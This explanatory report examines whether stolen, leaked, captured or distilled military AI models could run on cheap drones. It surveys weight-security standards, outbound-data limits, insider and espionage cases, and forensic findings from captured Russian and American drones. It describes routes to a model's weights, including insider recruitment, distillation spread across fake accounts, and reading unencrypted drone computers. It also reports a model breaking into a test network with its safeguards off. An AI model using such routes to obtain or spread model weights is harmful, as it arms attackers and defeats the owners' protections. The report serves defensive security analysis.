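# Stolen or leaked military AI on low-cost drones and homemade robots: feasibility and prevention

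## What military AI is, and what the claim requires

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for tasks that once needed human perception or judgement, such as finding vehicles in drone footage, steering an aircraft that has lost its radio link, transcribing intercepted calls and ranking possible targets. Most of it now rests on machine learning, in which engineers fit a program to examples instead of writing out its rules. Its use has grown fast. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports a Pentagon official's count of over 100,000 users for a single American system, up from about 50,000 in January 2026. Ukrainian firms sell much smaller systems, with recognition software on modules smaller than a bar of soap, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center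 for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

That growth has raised the worry that somebody could copy an AI model that a military built, or that a company guards, and run it on drones or ground robots made from commercial parts. This worry combines several claims, some much better supported than others, and "AI", "stolen" and "copy" can each mean quite different things.

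### What a copy gives its holder

The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, defines a model as the component of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. The definition comes from a 2023 US executive order. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that help determine those outputs. For example, a model that recognises vehicles takes in an image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers. The program combines those numbers with the weights, layer after layer, and typically outputs a list of boxes drawn on the image, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score.

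Training is the search for good weights. The developer runs labelled images through the program, measures how wrong the output is, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Running the model, which engineers call inference, does the arithmetic once for each new image and does not change the weights.

Training is the expensive part, and it happens before the file of weights exists. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now. Someone who gets hold of the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, the plan of layers that fixes where each number goes, and computing power to run it. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per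 thousand tokens (fragments of words). The copy also comes without the owner's restrictions or monitoring.

"Full use" needs two qualifications. The holder must be able to read the file, since encrypted weights are useless without the key. A copy also lacks any updates made after it was taken. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, which an organisation can isolate as a digital object, from the know-how behind them, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A thief with the file can run the stolen version and perhaps adjust it, but lacks the team that would build the next one. This matters a good deal in war because camouflage and decoys keep changing and, as CSIS notes, recognition models need continuous updates to stay accurate.

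RAND's reasoning also concerns very large models, and part of it reverses for small ones. Frontier model weights take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block. A small vision model lacks that protection, but it also cost far less to train, so having a copy saves less money.

### Three things called military AI

The AI on cheap drones is mostly a small onboard vision model. CSIS found that Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the models run on inexpensive chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. The main job is automatic target recognition, which means detecting an object, classifying it, and tracking it as it moves. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, defines terminal guidance as a drone's ability to continue toward a previously selected target after losing its link with the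 pilot. This is simpler than target recognition because a person has already identified the target, and the software only needs to follow one patch of the image. Even this was unreliable at first. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then diverted at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

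Sources disagree about how many drones now go further and choose targets themselves. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, because Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted examples found no components for operator control. Steckler writes that all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, but that sentence closes a passage about Ukrainian systems. Since the V2U evidence is physical and specific, the drone looks like a real exception. Other cases fall in between. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck a target itself but relied on a map that a person had drawn.

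The vision model only outputs labelled boxes, so a drone also needs autonomy software to read the camera, estimate the drone's position, decide when a detection is reliable enough to act on and pass commands to the flight controls. The Ukrainian firm ZIR combines a pretrained recognition model with a camera, a small computer and an open-source autopilot. CSIS reports that this kit is designed to fit almost any strike drone, and that fitting it to a new type takes from several weeks to a month. In its Russian study, CSIS treats IRRA, the onboard system made by Russia's ZALA Aero, as a whole architecture of sensing, analysis and decision support rather than a single algorithm. "Copying the AI" off such a drone could therefore mean taking only the weights or taking the entire program, which is more valuable but depends more on the machine it came from.

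Large offboard models run on servers. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, which merges intelligence and other data streams for commanders. Maven relied mainly on computer vision for years and has recently added frontier models. Steckler cites an official of the US mapping-intelligence agency who said that fewer than 100 targets were processed a day before computer vision, 1,000 with it, and 5,000 once Anthropic's model Claude was part of the workflow. Those figures measure pace, and Steckler sees no strategic success to match. Ukraine's Delta system plays a similar role and takes in tens of terabytes of data a day. These systems depend on secure data centres, and a senior Pentagon official quoted by Harper called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges. They depend just as much on their data feeds. Someone who copied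 the weights of a model inside Maven would have a capable general-purpose model, but none of the satellite images or intercepts that make Maven useful.

Somebody could copy the small vision model to a drone, since its developers built it to run there. They could also copy the autonomy software, but would have to adapt it to new sensors and a new airframe. The large models cannot run on drones today. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds that frontier models need more memory than drones can carry and respond too slowly for many fast-paced tasks. If current trends hold, GovAI expects it to take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's frontier models fit on most drones, and warns that they may not perform well even then. A drone could instead use a large model over a radio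 link, but an enemy can jam the link. For now, a stolen frontier model is more dangerous on a server, where it could help with planning or programming, than on a drone.

### How a copy changes hands

Theft means taking weights from their owner's computers or premises without permission, either by intrusion or through an insider. A leak means someone with access to the weights releases them, on purpose or by mistake. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing incidents at Meta and the French company Mistral. Capture means gaining possession of a device with the model on it, such as a drone that came down mostly intact.

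In distillation, someone collects a model's answers to a large number of inputs and trains a new model to imitate them, without copying the original model's file. The new model is an approximation, and its maker has to pay for the training. In an open release, the owner chooses to publish the weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that securing particular copies then no longer has any value.

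These definitions are harder to apply when a contractor keeps a copy of a model after the contract ends. According to CSIS, Ukraine's defence ministry lets vetted companies train their models on selected parts of its military dataset inside a protected environment. Suppose a company in an arrangement like this lawfully holds the finished model and keeps the file after the contract expires. This is not theft, because nobody broke in or made a copy without permission. It is not yet a leak either, because nobody new has the weights. It becomes a leak if an employee sells the file or an old server is sold with the disk still in it. If an engineer instead makes a private copy in the last week of the contract, that is theft by an insider. Whether simply keeping the copy is illegal depends on the contract and the country.

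A customer can also be left with a copy of a vendor's model when their contract ends. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, as saying that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other vendors. If a vendor's weights have been stored on a customer's machines, the two sides must settle who deletes them when the contract ends and who checks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a difficulty that deletion doesn't solve, which is that engineers take what they learned with them when they leave.

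The other awkward case is an ally that receives a model lawfully and passes it on. Lawful supply is routine. The American firm Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Quantum Systems has supplied more than 500 reconnaissance drones with onboard AI computers. If a recipient gave the recognition model to a third country, the act would fit the definition of a leak, since the recipient had access. But a transfer the owner had agreed to would also fit, and that is not a leak. The definition therefore needs the words "without the owner's consent". Those words also distinguish leaks from open release, because a developer who publishes weights has access to them too. If the ally loses the drone in battle and an enemy picks it up, that is capture rather than a leak.

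Only the terms of the transfer and the choice of what to load on an exported drone could prevent the ally case. Better security at the developer's own offices would have no effect on it.

### Who would use it

An individual relies on private money, retail parts and their own skill, and can build and test only a few machines. An armed group has members, funds and sometimes territory, but must find engineers and bring in components without the support of a state's industry. A state-backed group may receive parts, training, intelligence or a finished model from its sponsor, so what it can do depends largely on what the sponsor is willing to provide. A state can run intelligence operations against developers, collect wreckage from battlefields, retrain any models it obtains and manufacture in quantity.

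The boundaries between these kinds of actor shift. CSIS found that volunteer engineers in Russia, working at "garage" level, designed drones that the state later financed, standardised and mass-produced once they had proved effective at the front. States have the best chance of obtaining a guarded model but the least use for one, since many of them can train their own. A ready-made model would be most useful to an individual, who is badly placed to get it.

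### The six premises

For the worry to come true, six things have to hold:

1. Someone obtains a usable copy, by theft, leak, capture or distillation. A file that the holder cannot decrypt does not count.
2. The copy fits on cheap hardware and runs fast enough there to be of use in flight or on the ground.
3. It works on a different machine, with another camera, another airframe and other surroundings than those its developers trained and tuned it for.
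4. It beats what the user could download for free or train without much trouble. Otherwise the copy adds nothing.
5. The user can afford to field it, which includes testing, spare machines and trained people as well as the purchase price.
6. Defences do not stop it, whether they act on the drone's links and sensors or on the drone itself.

The claim requires all six premises to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. For illustration, if each premise had an 80% chance of holding and the six were independent, the chance that all held would be about 26%. This is not an estimate, because the premises are not independent and their odds differ by user and by model. A case for the threat has to show that all six hold for the same user and the same model, not in separate scenarios.

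The second and fourth premises are hard to satisfy together. A frontier model would easily beat freely available models in general ability, but it does not fit on the drone. A small recognition model fits, but its free competitors are good. ZIR trained its software on open-source data, and CSIS reports that the software distinguishes infantry, civilian cars, trucks, artillery and tanks. The best argument for the value of a small stolen model is its training data. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the firm Enabled Intelligence is to train drone models on 500,000 hours of war footage. An armed group could hardly collect that much footage, but a copy of the resulting weights would give it much of the benefit.

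The threat from stolen models depends on every premise, but cheap autonomous drones are dangerous even without a stolen model. Russian developers already build military applications on open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to CSIS, and Ukrainian engineers similarly use open-source vision software. If the fifth or sixth premise fails, because fielding costs too much or defences work, the wider danger from autonomous drones also shrinks, whereas it stays the same if the first fails. If the fourth fails because free models are good enough, even perfect protection of every guarded model would do little to stop dangerous people from getting capable drones.

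## Theft and leaks from developers, and how weights are guarded there

An attacker first needs a usable copy of the model, and the most direct way to get one is to take it from the organisation that trained it. Much of the current thinking about that risk goes back to a 2024 RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. AI companies had begun to promise stronger security as their models became more dangerous, but two companies could mean very different things by that. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials and senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and tried to find a real case of each kind of attack they listed.

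### RAND's scale

The list has 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes to a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories are digital: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing the main security system. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual forms of access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access, supply chains, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. Defences against one category don't protect against the others, so a company with flawless software can still lose its weights through a bribed employee.

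RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by the skill and resources they bring to an operation. Each security level should protect against the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers making untargeted attempts | Access controls, basic encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights only on servers, a log of every access, outside security tests |
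| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | No direct reading of the weights even by authorised staff, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outbound data, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except in production, eight layers |

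Among the people who might want a stolen drone model, a lone individual fits roughly into the first or second of these classes, and a well-resourced armed group into the third. Few besides states reach the fourth and fifth. If a developer actually meets SL3, an armed group is unlikely to steal the model on its own and would need a sponsor to steal it and pass it on.

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND's researchers asked experts to score each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score reflects the chance that a single operation brings the attacker closer to the weights of an average technology company with only SL1 protection. The experts rated eight vectors infeasible for the lower three classes but feasible for the upper two. They agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about strong ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody,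 while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL1 and SL2 therefore rest on near-consensus, while SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

A military that keeps a model on its most secret networks already meets one requirement of SL5, which is protection equivalent to the American rules for top-secret compartmented information. This does not guarantee that the model is safe, because several US intelligence agencies are among RAND's examples of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

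All of these scores date from 2024, and AI systems have become far better at hacking since. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models could break into a simulated company network with no planted weakness. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. The UK's cyber security centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

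RAND's definitions still hold, because they refer to kinds of attacker. The lists of measures are now less reliable, because RAND fitted them to what each kind of attacker could do in 2024. A crime syndicate with an unrestricted model of this strength might manage digital attacks that once took a state agency, so a company that takes every measure on the SL3 list may no longer be safe from the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses first, and AI probably helps less with bribery or physical break-ins than with software attacks. Even so, the 2024 scores for the digital categories now look too low for the weaker classes of attacker.

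### Where developers stand in 2026

Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May conference talk, that most AI labs were finishing SL2 and moving up to SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, places frontier companies broadly at SL3, with one or two measures closer to SL4. Both are judgements by informed observers rather than audit results. If the essay is right, the companies' defences should stop criminals and ordinary insiders but are not built to stop a capable state.

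The same essay lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. A misconfigured website system revealed the model Mythos Preview before its announcement, the company exposed source code for its programming tool by mistake, and an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same contractor incident. A few workers at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, and they could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took any weights, which matters because an owner can cut off an intruder's access to a model but can't stop them from using a stolen copy.

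Anthropic has published more about its protections than OpenAI has. It first applied ASL-3, a standard from its own scale of AI Safety Levels, to Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software.

The ASL-3 standard also does not cover some insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats ASL-3 must withstand. An amendment in May 2025 widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. RAND's SL3 aims to stop insiders, so a company can meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

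In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. It has also added goals for the physical security of its data centres, but writes that it cannot guarantee a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Work on the top level, SL5, has also started. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI labs, data-centre operators and chip suppliers, who are drafting a roadmap and a standard for SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in March and was updated in June. It contains 43 controls in 10 families, builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. This first version concentrates on buildings,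 hardware and staff because companies have to plan those years ahead. Even if the work stays on schedule, frontier weights will lack SL5 protection for at least another year or two.

All these estimates concern frontier AI companies, which have far more money for security than a typical maker of drone software. American defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information must meet the federal standard NIST SP 800-171, which RAND includes among its SL3 measures. A small drone company elsewhere may have nothing comparable, and could well be closer to the SL1 firm that RAND's experts imagined when they scored the attacks.

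### How the safeguards work

The first step is to reduce the number of copies, because each one needs its own protection and an attacker will look for the worst-protected one. At SL2, a developer keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, and either blocks stray copies or searches its network for them. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few central places, and researchers use an interface that runs or trains the model without giving them the file. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to make a copy, and no more than 50 should have direct access on an isolated network. Its experts disagreed about these numbers. Some wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Limiting access makes research harder, because popular software for debugging and studying models requires full access to the weights.

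An isolated network has no connection to the outside. The developer disables ports and wireless links, and guards stop people from taking electronic devices into or out of the room. Someone inside can work with the weights freely but can leave with only what they remember or have on paper. Isolation conflicts with selling access to a model over the internet, so SL5 makes an exception for models in production. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without the matching physical security, to measure how much they slowed its staff. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

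A military model that serves no public customers should be easier to isolate. But a drone's recognition model can't stay isolated, because it has to be loaded onto the drones, and loaded again each time the developers update it.

Ordinary encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but not in use, because a processor has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. A trusted execution environment removes much of this exposure by decrypting the weights inside a protected part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. The key is created there and never leaves, so even an administrator with full control of the server sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that adopting this technology was an important next step. In mid-2024, the versions for AI processors were immature and gave no protection against somebody with physical access to the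 chip, a weakness that matters less in a guarded data centre than it would on a downed drone.

Insider screening covers the people whom the technical barriers have to let in. At SL3, RAND recommends background checks for every employee and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or other sensitive systems. Staff also need an easy way to report concerns. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, other people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. A good reporting system might have caught some of those cases early. In the other cases, colleagues may have had nothing to notice, and a state-trained spy should be harder to spot than a disgruntled employee. Requiring approval from two people helps here because a thief then has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

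### Limits on outbound data

A developer can also limit how fast data leaves the place where the weights are stored. At 10 megabits a second, a 500-gigabyte model would take about 4.6 days to transfer. During that time the security team can notice the unusual traffic and cut it off, even if the attacker has defeated every other defence. The same limit gives much less protection to a 20-megabyte vision model, which would take only 16 seconds to transfer.

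RAND proposes much stricter limits than ten megabits a second. One of its SL3 examples is a server that lets researchers take out only 400 kilobytes an hour. For SL4, it suggests limiting the total flow out of the protected area each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. The table applies both limits, with the 5% calculated from the size of the large model.

| Limit on outbound data | 500-gigabyte model | 20-megabyte vision model |
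|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits a second | 4.6 days | 16 seconds |
| 5% of the large model's size per year | 20 years | 7 hours |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 143 years | 50 hours |

If a limit on outgoing data is set so that copying out a large model would take 20 years, the small one could still be copied out in less than a working day. Setting the yearly limit at 5% of the small model's size would allow only one megabyte a year to leave the protected area, which is less than a single phone photo. Nobody could work under that rule, so the developer of a small model has to choose between isolating it fully and accepting a limit that gives it almost no protection.

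Quantisation can shrink a large model to a quarter of its size with tolerable losses, which would cut the 4.6 days to little more than one. Part of a model may also be dangerous without the rest. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its real size. Anthropic calls its own outbound controls preliminary, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that they act in the network, whereas SL4 requires a hardware limit, such as a cable that cannot carry more data. An attacker who takes over the network equipment might be able to remove a software limit, but the cable's capacity would stay the same.

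RAND's experts debated the idea heatedly. Some thought it extremely useful with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The first group has the stronger case for models of hundreds of gigabytes, because of their size. RAND concedes that the approach may stop being workable if much smaller models gain capabilities that would be dangerous if they spread. Models small enough to run on a cheap drone can already recognise targets, so this has already happened if target recognition counts as such a capability.

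Developers can still protect a small model by controlling who holds copies and who can open them. Decoys may also help, because their value doesn't depend on file size. A developer places fake weights on a server that no employee has reason to touch, and an alarm goes off when somebody opens them. Anthropic has included fake weights in its plans, though RAND notes that many experts consider such traps ineffective.

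### What has actually leaked or been stolen

The best-known leak of weights is that of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, anyone could download the weights online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Later open-weight models have far surpassed both, so the leaks matter mainly as history. In both cases the weights apparently escaped through people outside the company who had received them lawfully, without a break-in at the developer. Better defences at Meta's own data centres would have made no difference. A military that shares a recognition model with contractors and allies takes the same kind of risk.

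The best-documented insider case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), trial evidence showed that Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. He was also dealing with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Police arrested him in March 2024.

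In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage counts but upheld the theft counts. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and ruled that it did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced to a day less than one year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four Chinese investment entities.

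Ding took documents about AI chips and supercomputing, not model weights, but the amount of data makes the case relevant to small models. Two thousand pages might come to tens of megabytes, about the size of a vision model for a drone. Ding, whom the judge considered a feeble thief, spent almost a year moving them out of one of the world's best-defended companies. A limit on outbound data designed to protect terabytes would not have detected the transfer. Experts surveyed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about theft of technical know-how rated recruiting insiders and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. They were judging know-how, which people can carry in their heads, but a 20-megabyte file is nearly as portable.

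Spies have also targeted drone makers directly. *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), from the Slovak security firm ESET, describes intrusions at three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe. ESET attributes them with high confidence to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The attackers approached their targets with fake job offers and used software that gives full control of an infected computer. One of the companies makes at least two drone models now used in Ukraine, and another reportedly builds drone software, according to SecurityWeek.

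ESET suspects the attackers wanted proprietary information and manufacturing know-how, partly because one of their files referred to drones. It does not mention model weights, and it says more about what the attackers probably wanted than about what they got. The report shows that a state with its own drone programme considers European drone makers worth attacking. If a company like these kept a recognition model on an engineer's computer, an intruder with full control of that computer could presumably have copied it.

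No theft of a military model's weights appears to be publicly documented as of December 2026. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A military that lost a model would have good reason not to disclose it, and might not even know, since copying leaves the original in place. Weights have leaked, insiders have taken files as large as model weights, and spies have entered the kind of company that develops such models, but nobody has publicly shown all of this happening to one military model.

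### Distillation

Someone who cannot reach the weights may still be able to imitate the model by distillation, which means training a new model on its answers. This needs no break-in, and with a commercial chatbot it may need only an ordinary account. The new model mostly picks up only the abilities that the copier's inputs brought out. RAND's experts agreed that nobody knew well how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

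Developers defend against distillation by limiting how many answers each account can get and by looking for abnormal volumes or patterns of questions. RAND recommends also adding up activity across all users, because a copier can spread the work over many fake accounts. These defences involve a compromise, because a company that sells a model's answers must still let customers get many of them.

A military recognition model is much harder to copy by querying it. It has no public accounts and takes its input from the drone's camera, so an outsider cannot send it queries. A contractor or soldier with legitimate access might be able to, but could often take the 20-megabyte file itself with less effort and a better result.

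Distillation would also save the copier less work than it does with a chatbot. To imitate a model that recognises armoured vehicles from the air, the copier needs many aerial pictures of them, including damaged, camouflaged and half-hidden ones. These pictures are scarce, as the half a million hours of war footage behind one American training project suggests. The guarded model would supply only the labels, which people can add by hand or with the help of a free model. The main exception is someone who has captured a working drone, which will keep producing answers for whoever holds it.

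## What captured drones have revealed

Every drone an army launches with a recognition model on board carries a copy of the model's weights. If the drone fails to explode or burn, the enemy may recover that copy. Stealing a frontier model's weights would instead require breaking into a guarded building. RAND's advice to keep few copies doesn't help much with drones because each one needs its own.

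If 1 drone in 100 comes down with its computer intact and readable, the chance that the enemy has at least one such computer after *n* launches is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 63% after 100 launches and 95% after 300. The 1% is made up, and real failures come in clusters, but even a low failure rate delays this only briefly when an army launches drones by the hundred. Drones with the same software version carry the same weights, so the enemy needs only one readable computer to get them.

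### From wreckage to a working copy

Having the wreck is not the same as having a usable model. A captor can gain four things from a drone, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. Identifying its parts, such as the computer, camera and radio, often with serial numbers and dates of manufacture.
2. Reading its data, which may include maps, flight logs, target lists, program code and the file of weights.
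3. Running its software, which means giving the program new images and getting its answers.
4. Maintaining and improving that software as targets, camouflage and surroundings change.

A captor could run the software in two ways. The first is to switch on the drone's own computer and feed it pictures in place of the camera's. This can work even if the captor cannot read any of the files, because the computer decrypts whatever it needs to fly. It gives the captor one working system, which they could use for distillation. The second is to run the software on other computers. The captor needs a readable copy to do this, and to equip a whole fleet with the original model.

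Maintaining a model recovered from a drone requires things the drone doesn't carry, above all the labelled images and code used to train the model. Developers also tend to convert a finished model into a form that runs well on one kind of chip but is awkward to retrain.

### The Molniya in Zaporizhzhia

The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced Russian attack drone that looks like a model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026, about half a dozen flew at Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that one failed to get around an apartment building on its way to a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded near a group of people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48.

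The fullest account of the drone is a New York Times report of 24 August, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian officers and forensic investigators told the newspaper that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that its software was to pick the exact point of impact once it was close, most likely the propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, said these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

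Investigators examined wreckage from this strike and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of those in the 6 July group was transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small commercial computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run recognition models. The Ukrainian officials said that the module from the July strike was unencrypted, so they could read its contents. They found terrain images, which the drone compared with its camera view to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

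The code is the strongest part of this evidence because it includes a list of targets, which is hard to explain unless the software was looking for them. A drone without an antenna may just be flying to preset coordinates, as drones have done for decades. DroneXL argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson, but it could use the computer only to navigate by landmarks.

Defenders can use this kind of data immediately, because terrain images show where the attacker plans to fly and a target list shows what needs guarding. But investigators would have to run the model to learn how well it works and what it mistakes for a propane tank.

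The identification of the computer is well supported. Ukrainian officials showed reporters debris from two Russian drones that had failed to detonate, and Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by an independent Russian outlet, points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The only public evidence for the terrain images and the target code is what Ukrainian officials have said.

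Ukraine has an interest in showing that Russia lets machines kill civilians, and in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. But its claim that the module was unencrypted is somewhat more believable because saying so goes against Ukraine's interest, by giving Russia a good reason to encrypt the next batch. The claim is also modest, since reading an unprotected computer takes no breakthrough.

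None of these reports says that Ukraine ran the Molniya's software. It probably could have, because the computer is an ordinary commercial product and, if the images and code were readable, the weights stored with them presumably were too. An army that had done this would have little reason to announce it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence either way.

Ukraine has taken apart other Russian weapons with the same type of computer. DroneXL lists the V2U, a variant of the Shahed attack drone, and the S-71M Monochrome cruise missile, whose module dates from March 2025. A manufacturing date helps investigators trace how the part reached Russia, but it doesn't show what software the part ran. United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that the V2U's drive held over 100 gigabytes of visual information, "potentially" enough to let the drone classify and select targets without a person.

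The word "potentially" is important there, because a drone that steers by terrain needs many pictures of the ground, and these could fill most of the drive, whereas a recognition model may take up only 20 megabytes. The amount of data also doesn't show what the software does with it. The pictures would be the least valuable part for someone who wanted to reuse the system elsewhere, since images of eastern Ukraine wouldn't help a drone find its way there.

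### The Hornet and the "cybernetic sleep"

The Hornet is an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply routes 50 to 150 kilometres behind the front. It has a wingspan of over 2.2 metres, weighs about 15 kilograms and flies one-way missions. It comes from a partnership Ukraine announced in July 2025 with Swift Beat, a company linked to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. By May 2026 Russian forces had captured a Hornet and reverse-engineered its hardware, but they lacked the proprietary software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, which draws on the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express.

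Ukrainian media have an interest in saying that Russia had the Hornet's airframe but not its program, because this reassures the American partner and the public that losing a Hornet does little harm. It is much easier to establish that Russia had the airframe than that it did not have the program, and Euromaidan Press does not explain how anyone on the Ukrainian side could know what Russian engineers had failed to extract.

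Most of what Russia has published about the inside of the Hornet comes from Dmitry Kuzyakin, chief designer of the Centre for Comprehensive Unmanned Solutions, which works on Russian drones. In June, Lenta.ru's *Стало известно об «игнорировании» американскими БПЛА российских средств РЭБ* (2026) quoted him as saying that the Hornet "ignores" Russian jamming because it uses optical odometry. Optical odometry estimates how far and in which direction a drone has moved from how the ground shifts between camera images, so it doesn't need a satellite signal, which an enemy could jam.

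In July Kuzyakin stressed the danger of the Hornet, telling the state broadcaster's site Vesti that the Americans had left the choice of target entirely to program code, which might hit a bus full of children (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). By 27 October he was playing down the technology, saying in Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026) that the drone has no "smart AI", only preset algorithms for navigation and recognition. By his account, it flies a set distance in a set direction from a known starting point. When it reaches a particular road, it turns along it, switches on recognition and searches for the types of object in its database.

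The July and October statements can both be true. A drone can follow a fixed route and then choose its own target from a fixed list of types, and it may well use a trained model to recognise those types. Calling that model an algorithm rather than AI changes the impression more than the facts. Still, the change in wording fits the purposes of the statements, which were to make the Hornet sound reckless in July and unimpressive in October.

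The October description is detailed enough to suggest that Kuzyakin's centre had already examined the software itself, but someone could have worked out much the same thing by inspecting the hardware and watching enough Hornets fly along roads.

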